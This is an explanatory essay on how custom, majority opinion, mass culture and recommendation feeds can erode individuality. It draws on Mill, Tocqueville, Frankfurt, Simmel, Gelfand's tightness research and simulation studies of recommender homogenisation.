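# Threats to individuality: custom, majority opinion, mass culture, advertising and algorithmic feeds

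## What is individuality, and in what ways can it be lost?

Since the nineteenth century, social and political thinkers have used "individuality" to mean living by one's own judgment and character. A person with individuality has worked out for themselves how to live, what to want and what to believe, instead of taking these from other people. The best-known defence of individuality is in *On Liberty* (1859), a short book by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill about the limits of society's authority over its members. Mill argued that governments were not the only danger, because people in a country with free institutions could still lose their individuality to the opinion of their neighbours.

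Alexis de Tocqueville, the French author of *Democracy in America*, had given a similar warning in the 1830s, and later critics gave similar warnings about mass entertainment, advertising and the software that ranks what people see online. They agree that modern societies can make people alike without using force, but they describe different losses. Some mean that people have become alike, some that each person's life has become narrow, and some that people's wants are no longer their own. Evidence of one of these losses is often not evidence of the others.

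### Mill on custom and choice

Mill expects everyone to agree that people should not merely copy one another, and that they should not live as if nothing had been learned before they were born. He thinks young people should learn what experience has taught. The dispute is over how adults should use that knowledge, and Mill argues that they should interpret it for themselves and find out which parts suit their own circumstances and character.

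Custom, meaning the inherited rules of conduct that the people around one keep up, is one form in which the experience of others comes down. Mill allows that it deserves some deference for that reason. But he has three objections to following it merely because it is custom:

- The experience behind the custom may be too narrow, or earlier generations may have misread it.
- The custom may be sound in general and still wrong for this person, because customs suit customary characters in customary circumstances.
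- Even a sound custom that suits the person gives them no practice in choosing if they follow it only as custom. Perception, judgment and even moral preference are like muscles, on Mill's view, and strengthen only with use.

The objection about practice is the most important. An adviser who never misread experience and knew each person's circumstances perfectly would remove the worries about error and fit, but Mill would still object to a life that consisted of taking the advice. People who choose their own plan of life have to observe, foresee, weigh, decide and hold to the decision, while letting the world choose requires only the ability to imitate. To show that this matters apart from results, Mill imagines machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the stunted human beings of his own day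 for these machines.

Mill then extends the argument from beliefs to desires. He expected his readers to agree that people's understanding should be their own, but to resist the same claim about desires, because many thought strong desires dangerous. Mill blames bad conduct on weak consciences rather than on strong desires, which he sees as the raw material of good character as well as bad. He says that people have a character when their desires express their own nature as they have developed it, and that without such desires they have no more character than a steam engine.

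Mill therefore complains that his contemporaries ask what people of their station usually do, or worse, what people of a higher station do. He thinks it no longer occurs to them to have "any inclination, except for what is customary", so they have no private wish to suppress in order to fit in. If he is right, a researcher could not find the problem by asking people whether they feel coerced, because the worst affected would sincerely say no.

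Mill took much of his ideal from Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and statesman who held that the proper aim of a human being is the fullest and most harmonious development of his powers. Humboldt named two conditions for this development, freedom and a variety of situations. Freedom lets people choose, and variety gives them different circumstances to grow up in and different ways of life to choose from. People who have freedom without variety choose, in Mill's phrase, "only among things commonly done".

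Mill saw variety disappearing from England. People of different ranks, neighbourhoods and trades had once lived in what amounted to different worlds, and now they read the same things, went to the same places and hoped for the same objects. He put this down to political reform, education, better communications and commerce, and above all to the growing power of public opinion. Leslie Stephen, a Victorian critic who wrote a history of Mill's school of thought, pointed out in *Politics and Ethics* that these were largely the changes Mill and his friends had campaigned for.

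### Difference, range and authorship

Three things can shrink when people lose individuality. *Difference between people* is how much people differ in what they do, like and think. *Range within a person* is how varied one person's experience, tastes and reading are. *Authorship* is how far people form and endorse their own desires and choices.

Two of Mill's own examples show that variety can exist without individuality. The first is fashion. Mill observes that everybody must dress like everybody else, but the style may change once or twice a year. Someone who keeps up will have worn many different clothes after ten years, yet will have looked like everyone else on any given day. The second is an older England where different classes lived in separate worlds. A priest, a merchant and a peasant lived very different lives, but as Stephen noted, an unalterable custom bound each class. A peasant's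 son who became a peasant added to the variety of England without having chosen his way of life.

Researchers who study recommender systems (software that picks the few items each user is shown from a very large stock) have defined difference and range exactly. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, place every item at a point on a line that stands for genre. Each user has an average position, the mean position of the items they consumed, and a spread around it, measured by the variance. The difference between users is the variance of their average positions, and the range within users is the average of their individual spreads. Dividing difference by range gives what they call the filter bubble effect, after Eli Pariser's 2011 term for personalisation that keeps people from seeing much outside their own preferences. The ratio is high when users' average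 positions are far apart and each user consumes a narrow range of genres.

Another measure, the Jaccard index, compares the titles two people have read, regardless of genre. It is the number of titles both have read divided by the number that at least one of them has read. It runs from 0 for people with no titles in common to 1 for people with identical lists.

An example shows why one number is not enough. Ann, Ben and Cara each read two titles, with no overlap between their lists. Then a recommender adds the same two titles, X and Y, to every list.

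| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reads | A, B | A, B, X, Y |
| Ben reads | C, D | C, D, X, Y |
| Cara reads | E, F | E, F, X, Y |
| Titles per person | 2 | 4 |
| Overlap between any two people | 0 | 2/6 |
| Share of all reading that goes to X and Y | 0 | 6/12 |

Each person's range has doubled. But Ann and Ben now read six titles between them and share two, so their overlap has risen from zero to a third, as it has for every other pair. X and Y account for half of the twelve readings. The recommender has therefore broadened everyone's reading while also causing homogenisation, a fall in the difference between people.

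The definitions from Anwar and colleagues give the same double result if the titles have places on the line, with Ann's at 0 and 2, Ben's at 5 and 7, Cara's at 10 and 12, X at 4 and Y at 8. Adding X and Y to each reader's titles raises range, the average spread, from 1 to about 6.7, and lowers difference, the variance of the three averages, from about 16.7 to 4.2. The ratio of difference to range drops from 16.7 to about 0.6, so the filter bubble has almost disappeared, partly because the three readers have moved closer together.

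In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) simulated users who learn about their own tastes as they consume. They found that recommendations led each user to explore more widely while making users more like one another. The simulation shows that the two effects can occur together under its assumptions, but it doesn't measure how often they do among real users.

These figures give no information about authorship, because the table would look the same whether Ann is delighted with X and Y, reads them every night and wishes she didn't, or has never thought about it.

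### Wanting to want

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to tell these three Anns apart in a 1971 paper on freedom of the will. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as wanting to watch another hour of video. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want another hour of video. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order desires in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He called these second-order volitions and thought that having them is essential to being a person.

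Frankfurt's main illustration is a pair of drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and he sides with that desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own", in a passage quoted by the political theorist Christian F. Rostbøll. The other addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, is moved by his desires and has no preference about which of them he acts on. He "does not care about his will", in Frankfurt's words, quoted in the university notes *Frankfurt's Theory*. Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is glad of his craving and wants to keep it.

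All three addicts may behave identically, so we cannot tell them apart from a record of their behaviour. Clicks and viewing hours have the same limitation. Evidence about authorship has to come from other sources, such as what people say about their habits on reflection, or what they do when offered a way to bind themselves in advance.

The idea also applies beyond addiction. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) describes a woman who became a lawyer to please her parents and deeply regrets it. She wants to do her job enough to turn up every day, but she wants to be a painter.

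The theory has a well-known difficulty. If a first-order desire counts as the person's own only when a second-order desire backs it, the second-order desire would seem to need a third, and so on without end. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan explains that Frankfurt introduced wholeheartedness to stop this regress. At some level the person is committed without reservation, and no conflict remains for a higher desire to settle.

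That answers the regress, but it explains little about where the commitment came from. Mill's contemporaries have no inclinations except customary ones, yet some of them may endorse those inclinations wholeheartedly. They would pass Frankfurt's test, but by Mill's they have no desires of their own, because they never took part in forming any. This is why the definition of authorship above requires people both to endorse their desires and to have helped form them.

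The philosopher John Gray, whom Patheos quotes, objects to the requirement about forming. He complains that Mill must deny individuality to a man who accepts the way of life he was born into "as an inheritance to be explored and enjoyed" and has no interest in trying another. Gray is probably too hard on Mill, who says that an intelligent following of custom is better than a mechanical one. Someone who explores an inheritance is presumably using some judgment on it. But the two still disagree, because Mill thinks that a person exercises judgment only in making a choice, and it is unclear how far someone chooses a life when they have never considered any other.

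### Is sameness a loss at all?

Sameness often isn't a bad sign. If everybody in a town buys bread from the same baker, it is probably because the bread is good.

In the model that Aridor and colleagues use, an item's value to a person is the sum of a part peculiar to that person and a part common to everybody, with a multiplier on the common part. You can't learn anything about your own tastes from other people's when the multiplier is zero, but when it is large, everyone has nearly the same preferences and well-informed people will choose nearly the same things. In their simulations, users who consumed a more diverse set of items were not always better off.

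Recommendation systems can also make people's choices more alike without serving them much better. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) reports simulations in which a recommender learned from behaviour that its own earlier recommendations had influenced. As this cycle repeated, users' choices overlapped more and more, with no matching gain in how well the items served them. The simulations compared these choices with what the same users would have consumed under ideal recommendations. That is the right comparison, but it is possible only in a simulation, where the researchers decide what each user truly prefers.

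Being different from other people may have little value. Stephen thought Mill overrated mere eccentricity, which is bad "so far as it is energy wasted" on trifles or hopeless projects. He also doubted that variety and energy always go together, since a stream flows more forcibly in a defined channel. A violinist who has done little but play since the age of six has a narrow range, and may have more individuality than anyone else in the room. Stephen added that a modern economy creates more kinds of career and, by the same process, requires people to be alike enough to work together.

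Mill can accept much of this. He replies that it matters how people come to live as they do, not only what they end up doing, and also "what manner of men they are that do it". On this view, two people who think hard and arrive at the same way of life have lost no individuality. The philosopher C. L. Ten, in a passage that The Victorian Web reproduces, finds two elements in Mill's idea: a readiness to make considered choices, and the content of those choices, since the right one depends on what sort of person is choosing.

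What people choose matters because Mill expected free people to choose differently. A man cannot get boots that fit unless someone makes them to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to pick from, and Mill doubted that fitting him with a life was any easier. So widespread sameness is, for him, evidence that people are not choosing. The strength of that evidence depends on how much people vary in what suits them. It is fairly strong for careers and religious belief, and weak for drinking water, which suits nearly everyone. Mill sometimes goes further and praises eccentricity as a service in itself, because an age in which opinion is tyrannical needs people who refuse to conform. Stephen's objection has some force here, because a person can be eccentric on purpose and still take every cue from the crowd by doing the opposite.

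Mill's case therefore rests mostly on authorship, but most of the available measurements are of difference or range, which are easier to observe. Writers have blamed the loss of individuality on several pressures. The oldest is custom, followed by majority opinion, mass culture (entertainment, news and goods made centrally and sold in the same form to very large audiences), advertising, search engines and recommendation feeds, and media with features such as autoplay that make them hard to put down.

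## How do customs hold people to one way of living in traditional communities?

In a small community, relatives and neighbours enforce custom, mostly by watching, talking and withholding help, so officials are rarely needed. If a young man in a farming village refuses the wife his parents have chosen, everybody hears about it within days because everybody knows him. He depends on these same people for help at harvest, a loan after a bad year, a share of the family land and the chance to marry someone else.

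Neighbours can hold a person to custom through gossip, without threatening him. Gossip takes almost no effort and reaches everyone he deals with. If he still refuses to conform, a few households stop lending to him or inviting him, and others follow because they don't want to become the next subject of gossip. He can't easily replace these ties elsewhere, since people in the next village will ask people in his own what he is like.

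Most people comply with custom because they expect to be punished otherwise, so punishment is rare. A visitor could spend a year in a village without seeing anyone shunned, and conclude that the villagers simply like living the same way.

Children learn customs long before they can break them, and they learn many of them as facts. A child who has only ever seen couples live with the husband's parents learns that this is where couples live. Some evidence suggests that people move from "everyone does this" to "this is right". Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked people around the world to rate 150 pairings of a behaviour with a situation, such as singing on a bus. The pairings that people thought more common also tended to be the ones they thought more appropriate, with a correlation of 0.84. Some of that must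 be because people avoid doing what others frown on. But earlier research, some of it by members of the same team, suggests that people also judge unusual behaviour to be wrong. The tendency was slightly stronger in societies with a more individualistic morality, where people rely less on traditional authorities to tell them what is right, so weakening those authorities does not remove this source of pressure.

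Fear of gossip and customs learned in childhood both weaken people's control over their own lives, but in different ways. A man who marries as his parents wish because he fears gossip still has a wish of his own, which he suppresses. If he had never imagined choosing for himself, he would have no such wish to suppress. Mill complained that his contemporaries lacked such wishes.

### The small town and the city

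The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *The Metropolis and Mental Life* (1903) that custom depends on neighbours who know each other, so it should weaken where they don't. He traced the deepest problems of modern life to the individual's claim to stay independent of overwhelming social forces, including historical heritage. He described life in small towns and the countryside as having a "slower, more habitual, more smoothly flowing rhythm", in the translation on German History in Documents and Images. He also thought that a small circle watches its members' conduct and outlook more anxiously than a large one does.

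Simmel argued that city people meet too many strangers to respond to them all, so they become reserved and leave one another alone. He concluded that the metropolis gives the individual "a type and degree of personal freedom" found nowhere else. Klinenberg (2012) quotes this remark in *Going solo*, a study of people who live alone, and adds that Simmel had watched his native Berlin grow from about 460,000 people to more than 2 million. Many of Simmel's contemporaries mourned the old way of life, and he criticised writers such as Nietzsche and Ruskin, who believed that cities crushed the individual spirit.

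Simmel's view seems to conflict with Mill's, since Mill blamed commerce and better communications for making English people alike. Both can be right if Mill is describing how much people differ from one another and Simmel is describing how much say they have in their own lives. A blacksmith's son who moves to Berlin may end up dressing like a million other Berliners, but he may also have more say in how he lives, because he has left the people who expected him to be a blacksmith. Simmel offers no measurements, though, and his argument assumes that migrants leave such people behind, when those who settle among cousins from the same village still live with some of them.

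### Tight and loose cultures

Traditional communities differ in how strictly they hold people to their customs. In 1968 the anthropologist Pertti Pelto compared 21 traditional societies and called them "tight" when they had clear norms and punished deviation severely, and "loose" when their norms were vague and they tolerated deviation. According to the psychologist Michele Gelfand's *Culture's Constraints* (2012), Pelto rated each society on features such as political control, corporate ownership, rule by religious authorities and the legitimate use of force, and combined the ratings into a score.

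The tightest societies Pelto scored included the Hutterites, a Christian sect whose members hold property in common, and the Israeli kibbutzim. The loosest included the !Kung of the Kalahari desert, the Cubeo of the Amazon and the Skolt Lapps of northern Europe. The kibbutzim are the most surprising, because settlers founded them in the twentieth century as a deliberate break with the past. Customs evidently don't have to be old to be strict. Kibbutz members depended on one another for their living, as villagers do, and that may matter more than the age of their customs. But Pelto's scores can't settle this, because he counted corporate ownership as one element of tightness.

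Gelfand and her colleagues applied the idea to modern nations in a survey published in 2011. They asked 6,823 people, about half of them students, in 33 nations how far they agreed with six statements about their country, for example that others strongly disapprove when someone acts inappropriately, and that people almost always comply with social norms. Pakistan had the highest tightness score at 12.3 and Ukraine the lowest at 1.6, with the United States at 5.1 and the United Kingdom at 6.9. The same people also rated how appropriate 12 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing and eating, would be in 15 situations. People in tighter nations accepted fewer behaviours across the situations, with a correlation of 0.55, so the statements seem to reflect how much latitude people think they have in daily life.

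The researchers expected tighter norms where people had faced more danger, since people under threat have to coordinate to survive and can't tolerate many who go their own way. After controlling for national wealth, they found that tightness correlated with population density in 1500 (0.77), with food deprivation (0.52), with floods, cyclones and droughts (0.47), and with threats to territory from neighbouring states between 1918 and 2001 (0.41).

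Gelfand and her colleagues also found that where situations leave people less freedom in how to act, people describe themselves as more cautious and dutiful, with more control over their impulses and a greater need for structure. If living under strict norms causes this, people who grow up under them need less and less policing because they learn to police themselves. The survey can't show whether the norms shape the traits or the traits shape the norms, and the researchers think the influence probably runs both ways.

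Tight nations also have more autocratic governments, more police per head and more restricted media, so their scores may partly reflect fear of the state rather than of the neighbours. Only about 13 per cent of the variation in individual answers on the tightness scale was between nations. The rest was between people of the same nation, though some of that will be noise. An average for Pakistan or Ukraine is therefore a poor guide to how strictly any one family or village lives there.

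### Kinship and conformity

The villager in the example above was vulnerable because the same people were his relatives, lenders, workmates and marriage brokers. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, tried to measure this kind of dependence. Their kinship intensity index combines five features that anthropologists recorded in 1,291 populations, on average around 1900:

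- a preference for marrying cousins
- marriage of one man to several wives
- several generations of a family living together
- descent through one parent's side only
- clans that live in one place, or villages whose members marry each other

Each of these keeps a person's ties inside one group. Someone who marries a cousin, for instance, gains in-laws who were already relatives. In a companion paper, *Kin Networks and Institutional Development*, Schulz (2022) credits Augustine of Hippo with noticing in the fifth century that marrying outside the kin group widens a person's social relations. Schulz and colleagues argue that people in dense kin groups do well by being loyal, obedient and similar to one another, and that their psychology adapts to this.

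They then propose a historical reason why such ties are weak in western Europe. From late antiquity the Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, banned marriages between relatives, eventually as far as sixth cousins. It also opposed polygamy and legal adoption, encouraged people to marry by choice and often required new couples to set up their own households. By 1500, on this account, much of Europe lived in small independent families. They predict that populations that spent more centuries under these rules will be less conformist today.

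Across countries, exposure to the Western Church correlated more strongly with measures of individualism and independence (0.61 to 0.79 in absolute value) than with measures of conformity and obedience (0.01 to 0.51). The importance people attach to behaving properly was unrelated to Church exposure.

Comparisons between countries prove little because countries differ in so many ways, so the paper's most interesting test is the one on the children of immigrants. Schulz and colleagues studied more than 13,000 adults born in European countries to immigrant mothers. They compared people who had grown up in the same country but whose mothers came from different ones, so schools, laws and wealth in the country of residence could not explain the results. An extra thousand years of the Western Church in the mother's country was associated with a conformity and obedience score that was lower by 29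 per cent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). A rise of one standard deviation in kinship intensity was associated with a score about 12 per cent of a standard deviation higher.

These effects are modest, but they appear in people who grew up far from the villagers who might have watched them. This suggests that parents pass on some of the conformity that custom requires, even without the neighbours who enforced it. The kinship result also held when the researchers compared people whose families came from the same country but spoke the languages of different ethnic groups.

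The story about the Church has fared worse. Even in the original test, a century under the Eastern Church predicted a larger drop in conformity than a century under the Western Church, although the Eastern Church never adopted the broad bans on cousin marriage and showed little enthusiasm for enforcing the rules it had. Later work by other researchers raised more basic problems:

- Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, point out that neighbouring nations with a common ancestry are not independent pieces of evidence. They used a family tree of languages to allow for this. The drop in kinship intensity for each century under the Western Church then shrank from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.06. They did not re-test conformity itself.
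- Le Bris and Gay (2023), in *Distance to innovations, kinship intensity, and psychological traits*, argue that western European families were already small before the Church made its rules. On their account, complex families spread outwards from the early centres of agriculture, and western Europe was a long way from these. Distance from the centres predicted kinship intensity better than the Church did. When they added distance to the immigrant test, the Church no longer predicted conformity, though it still predicted individualism.
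- The historians Brian Connolly, Hans Hummer and Sara McDougall, writing for the American Historical Association (2020), object that no Church of the early Middle Ages had the power to impose such a change, and that there is no evidence that ordinary people obeyed. They add that cousin marriage was rampant in Europe between 1750 and 1850, when families used it as an economic strategy.

Degroot, Gobbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "Kin Networks and Institutional Development"*, re-ran the calculations in Schulz's companion paper and found only two minor errors, neither of which changed the estimates. This supports the arithmetic, but the critics dispute what the figures mean. None of them has shown that dense kinship and conformity are unrelated, and le Bris and Gay accept that the two are linked. So the claim that people conform more where kin ties are dense is much better supported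 than the claim that medieval bishops loosened those ties.

### Are customs loosening?

In 2023 and 2024, Eriksson and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 pairings of a behaviour with a situation. They found that norms varied much more between situations than between societies. People nearly everywhere thought worse of laughing in a library than of laughing at a party. Societies with a more individualistic morality were more permissive in general, but stricter about behaviour that inconveniences other people.

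For 12 of the behaviours, in 10 situations, the researchers could compare the new ratings with ones that Gelfand's team had collected between 2000 and 2003. The comparison covered 26 societies, 22 of them in the main analysis. Norms had become more permissive overall, but by only about 0.03 points on a six-point scale. Some behaviours moved much further than that, in both directions:

| Behaviour | Change in average rating | Share of the 22 societies where the rating rose |
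|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 96% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

Ratings fell most for behaviour that people consider inconsiderate or vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues had expected people to become more relaxed about vulgarity, and they suggest that people may now see it as a way of offending others. But people had become slightly more tolerant of cursing, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

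The sample is a poor guide to traditional communities. Respondents were 27 years old on average, and at least 55 per cent were students. The researchers found almost no difference in moral priorities between students and others, which makes the high share of students less of a problem, but few respondents can have been elderly villagers. The researchers also asked only what people consider appropriate, and left for later research how people enforce these norms, whether by confrontation, gossip or ostracism.

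These norms also differ from the ones that worried Mill. A young woman who now feels free to cry on a bus may still have no say in whom she marries.

### What people get from custom

People often have good reasons to keep customs that restrict them. Farmers who share water or a harvest need everyone to turn up at the right time. Early anthropologists found that farming societies trained children strictly to comply, while hunter-gatherer societies were more lenient. Gelfand also cites mathematical models in which groups under greater threat must punish deviants more harshly to maintain cooperation.

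Custom also comes with help. In figures that Schulz and colleagues collected from Italy, people borrow more from family and friends and less from banks in provinces where more people marry their cousins. An uncle, unlike a bank, may care whom a borrower marries, but he may also lend to someone a bank would turn away. A person who breaks away from the uncle also gives up his loan, and whether that is worthwhile depends on whether there is a bank to borrow from.

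Mill granted that customs also preserve the experience of earlier generations. But a custom may outlast the danger that once justified it, and people who learned it as a fact have trouble noticing. Past threats may explain why a nation has strict norms without showing that it still needs them.

Pelto suspected that tight and loose societies produce "different kinds of comforts and anxieties". Gelfand expects people who move from a loose culture to a tight one to feel the strain of being watched, and people who move the other way to feel lost, with no clear idea of what others expect.

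It is therefore risky to treat "traditional community" as a single way of life. The !Kung and the Hutterites would both qualify, yet they are at opposite ends of Pelto's ranking. Gelfand adds that every culture is strict about some matters and relaxed about others. In all 33 nations, people saw little latitude in how to behave at funerals and job interviews, and a lot at parties and in public parks.

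Some strict communities also let a few eccentrics break rules that bind everyone else. Court jesters could mock their masters, and Russian Orthodox Christians revered "holy fools" such as Basil the Blessed, who went about sixteenth-century Moscow almost naked and, according to tradition, rebuked Ivan the Terrible to his face. The Church later made Basil a saint. Such figures show that custom can leave room for very odd lives, but the role of holy fool was itself customary, and the community decided who could fill it. The role would not have helped a villager who wanted to choose his own wife but otherwise live much like his neighbours.

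## How can a majority silence people without punishing them by law?

A villager worries about his neighbours' opinion because he needs their loans and their help at harvest. In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville argued that a writer in a large country, who does not depend on his neighbours in this way, also has a great deal to fear from majority opinion, even if the law protects his right to publish. After travelling through the United States in 1831 and 1832, Tocqueville wrote that he knew of no country with "so little true independence of mind and freedom of discussion", although Americans had elections, a free press and no king.

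Part of Tocqueville's argument was about law. Americans elected their state legislators for very short terms, the legislators dominated the governors, and in some states voters chose the judges too. Anyone the majority wronged had nowhere to complain, because the majority also filled the juries and the militia. Tocqueville did not think such abuses were frequent, but he thought the country's habits did more than its laws to prevent them. His more original argument was about people who had never been tried in court.

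### The writer whom nobody arrests

Tocqueville traced the majority's moral authority to two beliefs. One was that many people together have more wisdom than any one person, which he called the theory of equality applied to the intellect. The other was that the interests of the many should come before those of the few. Someone who accepts both beliefs will find it hard to justify disagreeing once most people have made up their minds, because it looks both conceited and selfish.

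In Tocqueville's account, Americans argued freely while a question was open and stopped once the majority had decided it. An author who went on arguing was not arrested, but he could forget about a political career, since only the people he had offended could give him one. His opponents abused him daily. Before he published, he had believed that many others agreed with him, and they did, but now they kept quiet and left him on his own. In the end he grew tired and fell silent, as if he were sorry for having told the truth.

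The majority depends heavily on these silent friends. Tocqueville imagines it telling the dissenter that he may keep his life, his property and his civil rights, but that "you are henceforth an alien among your people". It warns him that even those who are surest of his innocence will abandon him, for fear of being shunned too. Nobody has to punish his sympathisers, because they desert him on their own, and each one who leaves makes him look more isolated than he is.

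Tocqueville thought a king could control what his subjects did without changing what they wanted. He wrote that the Spanish Inquisition never managed to keep anti-religious books out of circulation, but that the American majority suppressed them more effectively because it "removes the wish of publishing them". He granted that this pressure could do good, for example by discouraging obscene books.

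People who no longer wish to publish an opinion may or may not still hold it. Tocqueville's evidence is mostly of people who still did. Some Americans spoke frankly to him, a foreigner who would soon leave, about what they thought was wrong with their laws and with democracy, but they said something else in public. He predicted that every American reader would condemn his book aloud and that many would acquit him in private. He was wrong about the public condemnation, since many American reviewers praised the book, but we can't learn from public reactions what readers thought in private.

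### Why equals trust the crowd

Americans were proud of thinking for themselves. In *Democracy in America, Volume 2* (1840), Tocqueville remarked that they followed the maxims of Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing on authority, without having read him. He then had to explain why such people deferred to the majority.

Tocqueville's explanation starts from the fact that everybody takes most beliefs on trust. Nobody lives long enough to check them all, and he considered this trust healthy because it leaves time to think hard about a few. In an aristocracy, people trust a person or a class they consider better informed. Among equals, each person sees that his neighbour has about the same abilities as himself, so he has no reason to take his word. But this likeness gives equals great confidence in the public as a whole, because if everyone judges about equally well, the truth probably lies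 with the greater number.

People have some reason to trust a majority, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose that each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and that people judge independently. The majority of three people will then be right about 65 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 people about 98 per cent of the time. But if 98 of the 101 merely copy what most of the other three think, the majority will be right only about 65 per cent of the time. A crowd therefore deserves much less trust when its members defer to one another, as Tocqueville believed Americans did.

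Tocqueville also thought that being outnumbered weakens people's confidence in themselves. A man is proud to be the equal of any one of his fellow citizens, but he feels insignificant when he compares himself with all of them together. He can still differ from others within limits. Tocqueville saw countless, ever-changing Christian sects in America, but he found that nobody tried to attack or defend Christianity itself.

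Mill reviewed the book and disagreed about the cause. According to *Individuos perdidos en la multitud* (Pollitzer, 2012), he replied that individuals counted for no more in England than anywhere else, even though England was an aristocracy. He blamed the size of the mass and its new ability to act together. If Mill was right, a large, unequal country whose people can easily coordinate is no safer from majority opinion than an equal one.

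### Majority rule and majority opinion

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that society can enforce its own orders, and he called this "social tyranny". People had first feared the tyranny of the majority as something that officials would carry out. The penalties of social tyranny are usually milder than the law's, but it leaves "fewer means of escape" and reaches much further into the details of life. Mill thought that the law was less oppressive in England than in most of Europe, but that public opinion was perhaps more so.

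Majority opinion is a social force, whereas majority rule is a procedure for making decisions. Under majority rule, people vote on a definite question, somebody counts the votes, and the losers can try again. Tocqueville thought that American parties accepted the procedure because each of them hoped to win some day. Nobody counts majority opinion, which covers matters that have never been put to a vote, such as whether to go to church, and the losers have no set date for another chance. Tocqueville expected it to be extremely powerful even without democracy, among equals who lived under a king.

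A loud minority can also silence people if everyone else overestimates its size. Mill wrote that the will of the people means in practice the will of the majority, or of "those who succeed in making themselves accepted as the majority".

In the notes to *Democracy in America, Volume 1*, Tocqueville reports a conversation about people who had a legal right but were afraid to use it because of the majority. He asked a man in Pennsylvania why he had seen no Black voters at a polling place. The man replied that free Black people had an undisputed right to vote but were afraid of mistreatment, and that the magistrates could not protect them against the prejudices of the majority. Tocqueville asked whether the majority, having made the laws, also claimed the right to break them.

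Mill argued that society may use law or public opinion to coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. People may still argue or plead with him for his own good. Opinion is much harder to limit than law, though, because people are free to choose their company. Mill accepted this freedom and said we may avoid someone we disapprove of, so long as we don't make a show of it. But if a hundred people each quietly avoid someone, they can leave him as isolated as Tocqueville's author without any of them coercing him.

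### A power that looks after people

Towards the end of the 1840 volume, Tocqueville describes another danger, which later writers call soft despotism. He says the old words "despotism" and "tyranny" do not fit it, and he can find no name for it himself. He pictures a great many equal and similar people, each absorbed in small pleasures and hardly aware of anyone beyond family and friends. A government stands over them, provides for their security, makes their pleasures easy, manages their main concerns and directs their work. It resembles a parent, except that a parent prepares children for adulthood and this government tries to keep them children. It seldom forces anyone to act, but it covers society with small, complicated rules that even energetic people can't get past. In time it would spare people "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

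People experience soft despotism differently from the tyranny of the majority. The author who loses his friends knows what he thinks and what he lost by saying it. People under soft despotism have no such conflict with the government, which gives them much of what they want. They lose the habit of running their own lives, much as Mill feared that people who only follow custom would lose the ability to choose. A majority treats a few dissenters harshly, while a government of this kind affects everybody a little, every day.

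Tocqueville did not think elections would cure citizens' dependence. They would shake it off only long enough to choose a master, and people who had given up managing their own affairs would choose badly. He thought freedom in small matters might be even more necessary than freedom in great ones, because people meet small restrictions every day and gradually stop exercising their will. He offered this as a forecast and did not claim that it already described the United States.

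Halikias (2025) argues in *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination* that the two dangers are closely connected, because people who believe in equality refuse to obey any particular superior and so submit more readily to impersonal powers such as public opinion, the administrative state and the market. This fairly explains why Tocqueville feared both, but a measure that weakens one may strengthen the other. If a government hands its powers back to small towns, citizens get more practice in running their own affairs, but neighbours also gain more power over anyone who is odd.

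### How silence spreads

In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a theory, the spiral of silence, that helps explain why people like Tocqueville's silent friends keep quiet. People fear isolation, so they watch for signs of which opinions are gaining ground. As Nekmat (2019) explains, people who believe their view on a contentious issue differs from the dominant one don't voice it in public. Their silence makes the view seem rarer than it is, which discourages others who hold it from speaking, and so on. Nekmat thinks this helps to explain why the 2016 Brexit referendum and that year's American presidential election surprised so many people. It may, since people can act in a voting booth on views they haven't voiced, but polls can also be wrong simply because pollsters questioned the wrong mix of people.

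Some people go beyond silence and say what they don't believe. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his model, a person deciding what to say weighs the effect on the outcome, the effect on their reputation, and the satisfaction of speaking their mind. One voice hardly changes the outcome in a large society, so the choice is mainly between reputation and self-expression. Tocqueville had already argued that weak people may have to do things they don't approve of, but that pretending to approve "befits the temper of a lackey".

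Kuran also argues that when enough people lie about their opinions, the lie eventually changes what they think in private. People get most of their facts and arguments from what others say, so objections that nobody voices become hard to think of. If so, a majority that at first only makes people hide their opinions can eventually keep them from forming dissenting ones. People would then have less part in shaping their own views, as well as differing less in public.

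The number of people who speak up can depend on very small differences. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point in 1978 with an example about riots that also applies to opinions. In a hypothetical town, ten people privately disagree with the majority. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out first. A needs nobody, B needs one person, C needs two, and so on up to J, who needs nine. A speaks, then B, then C, until all ten have spoken.

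In a second town everything is the same except that B is slightly more cautious and waits for two people.

| Person | Threshold in first town | Speaks? | Threshold in second town | Speaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | Yes | 2 | No |
| C | 2 | Yes | 2 | No |
| D | 3 | Yes | 3 | No |
| E to J | 4 to 9 | Yes | 4 to 9 | No |

In the second town, A speaks and everyone else stays silent, waiting for others to speak first. The average threshold is only slightly higher than in the first town, 4.6 instead of 4.5, and no private opinion has changed. But a visitor would meet ten dissenters in the first town and only one in the second, who would seem like a crank.

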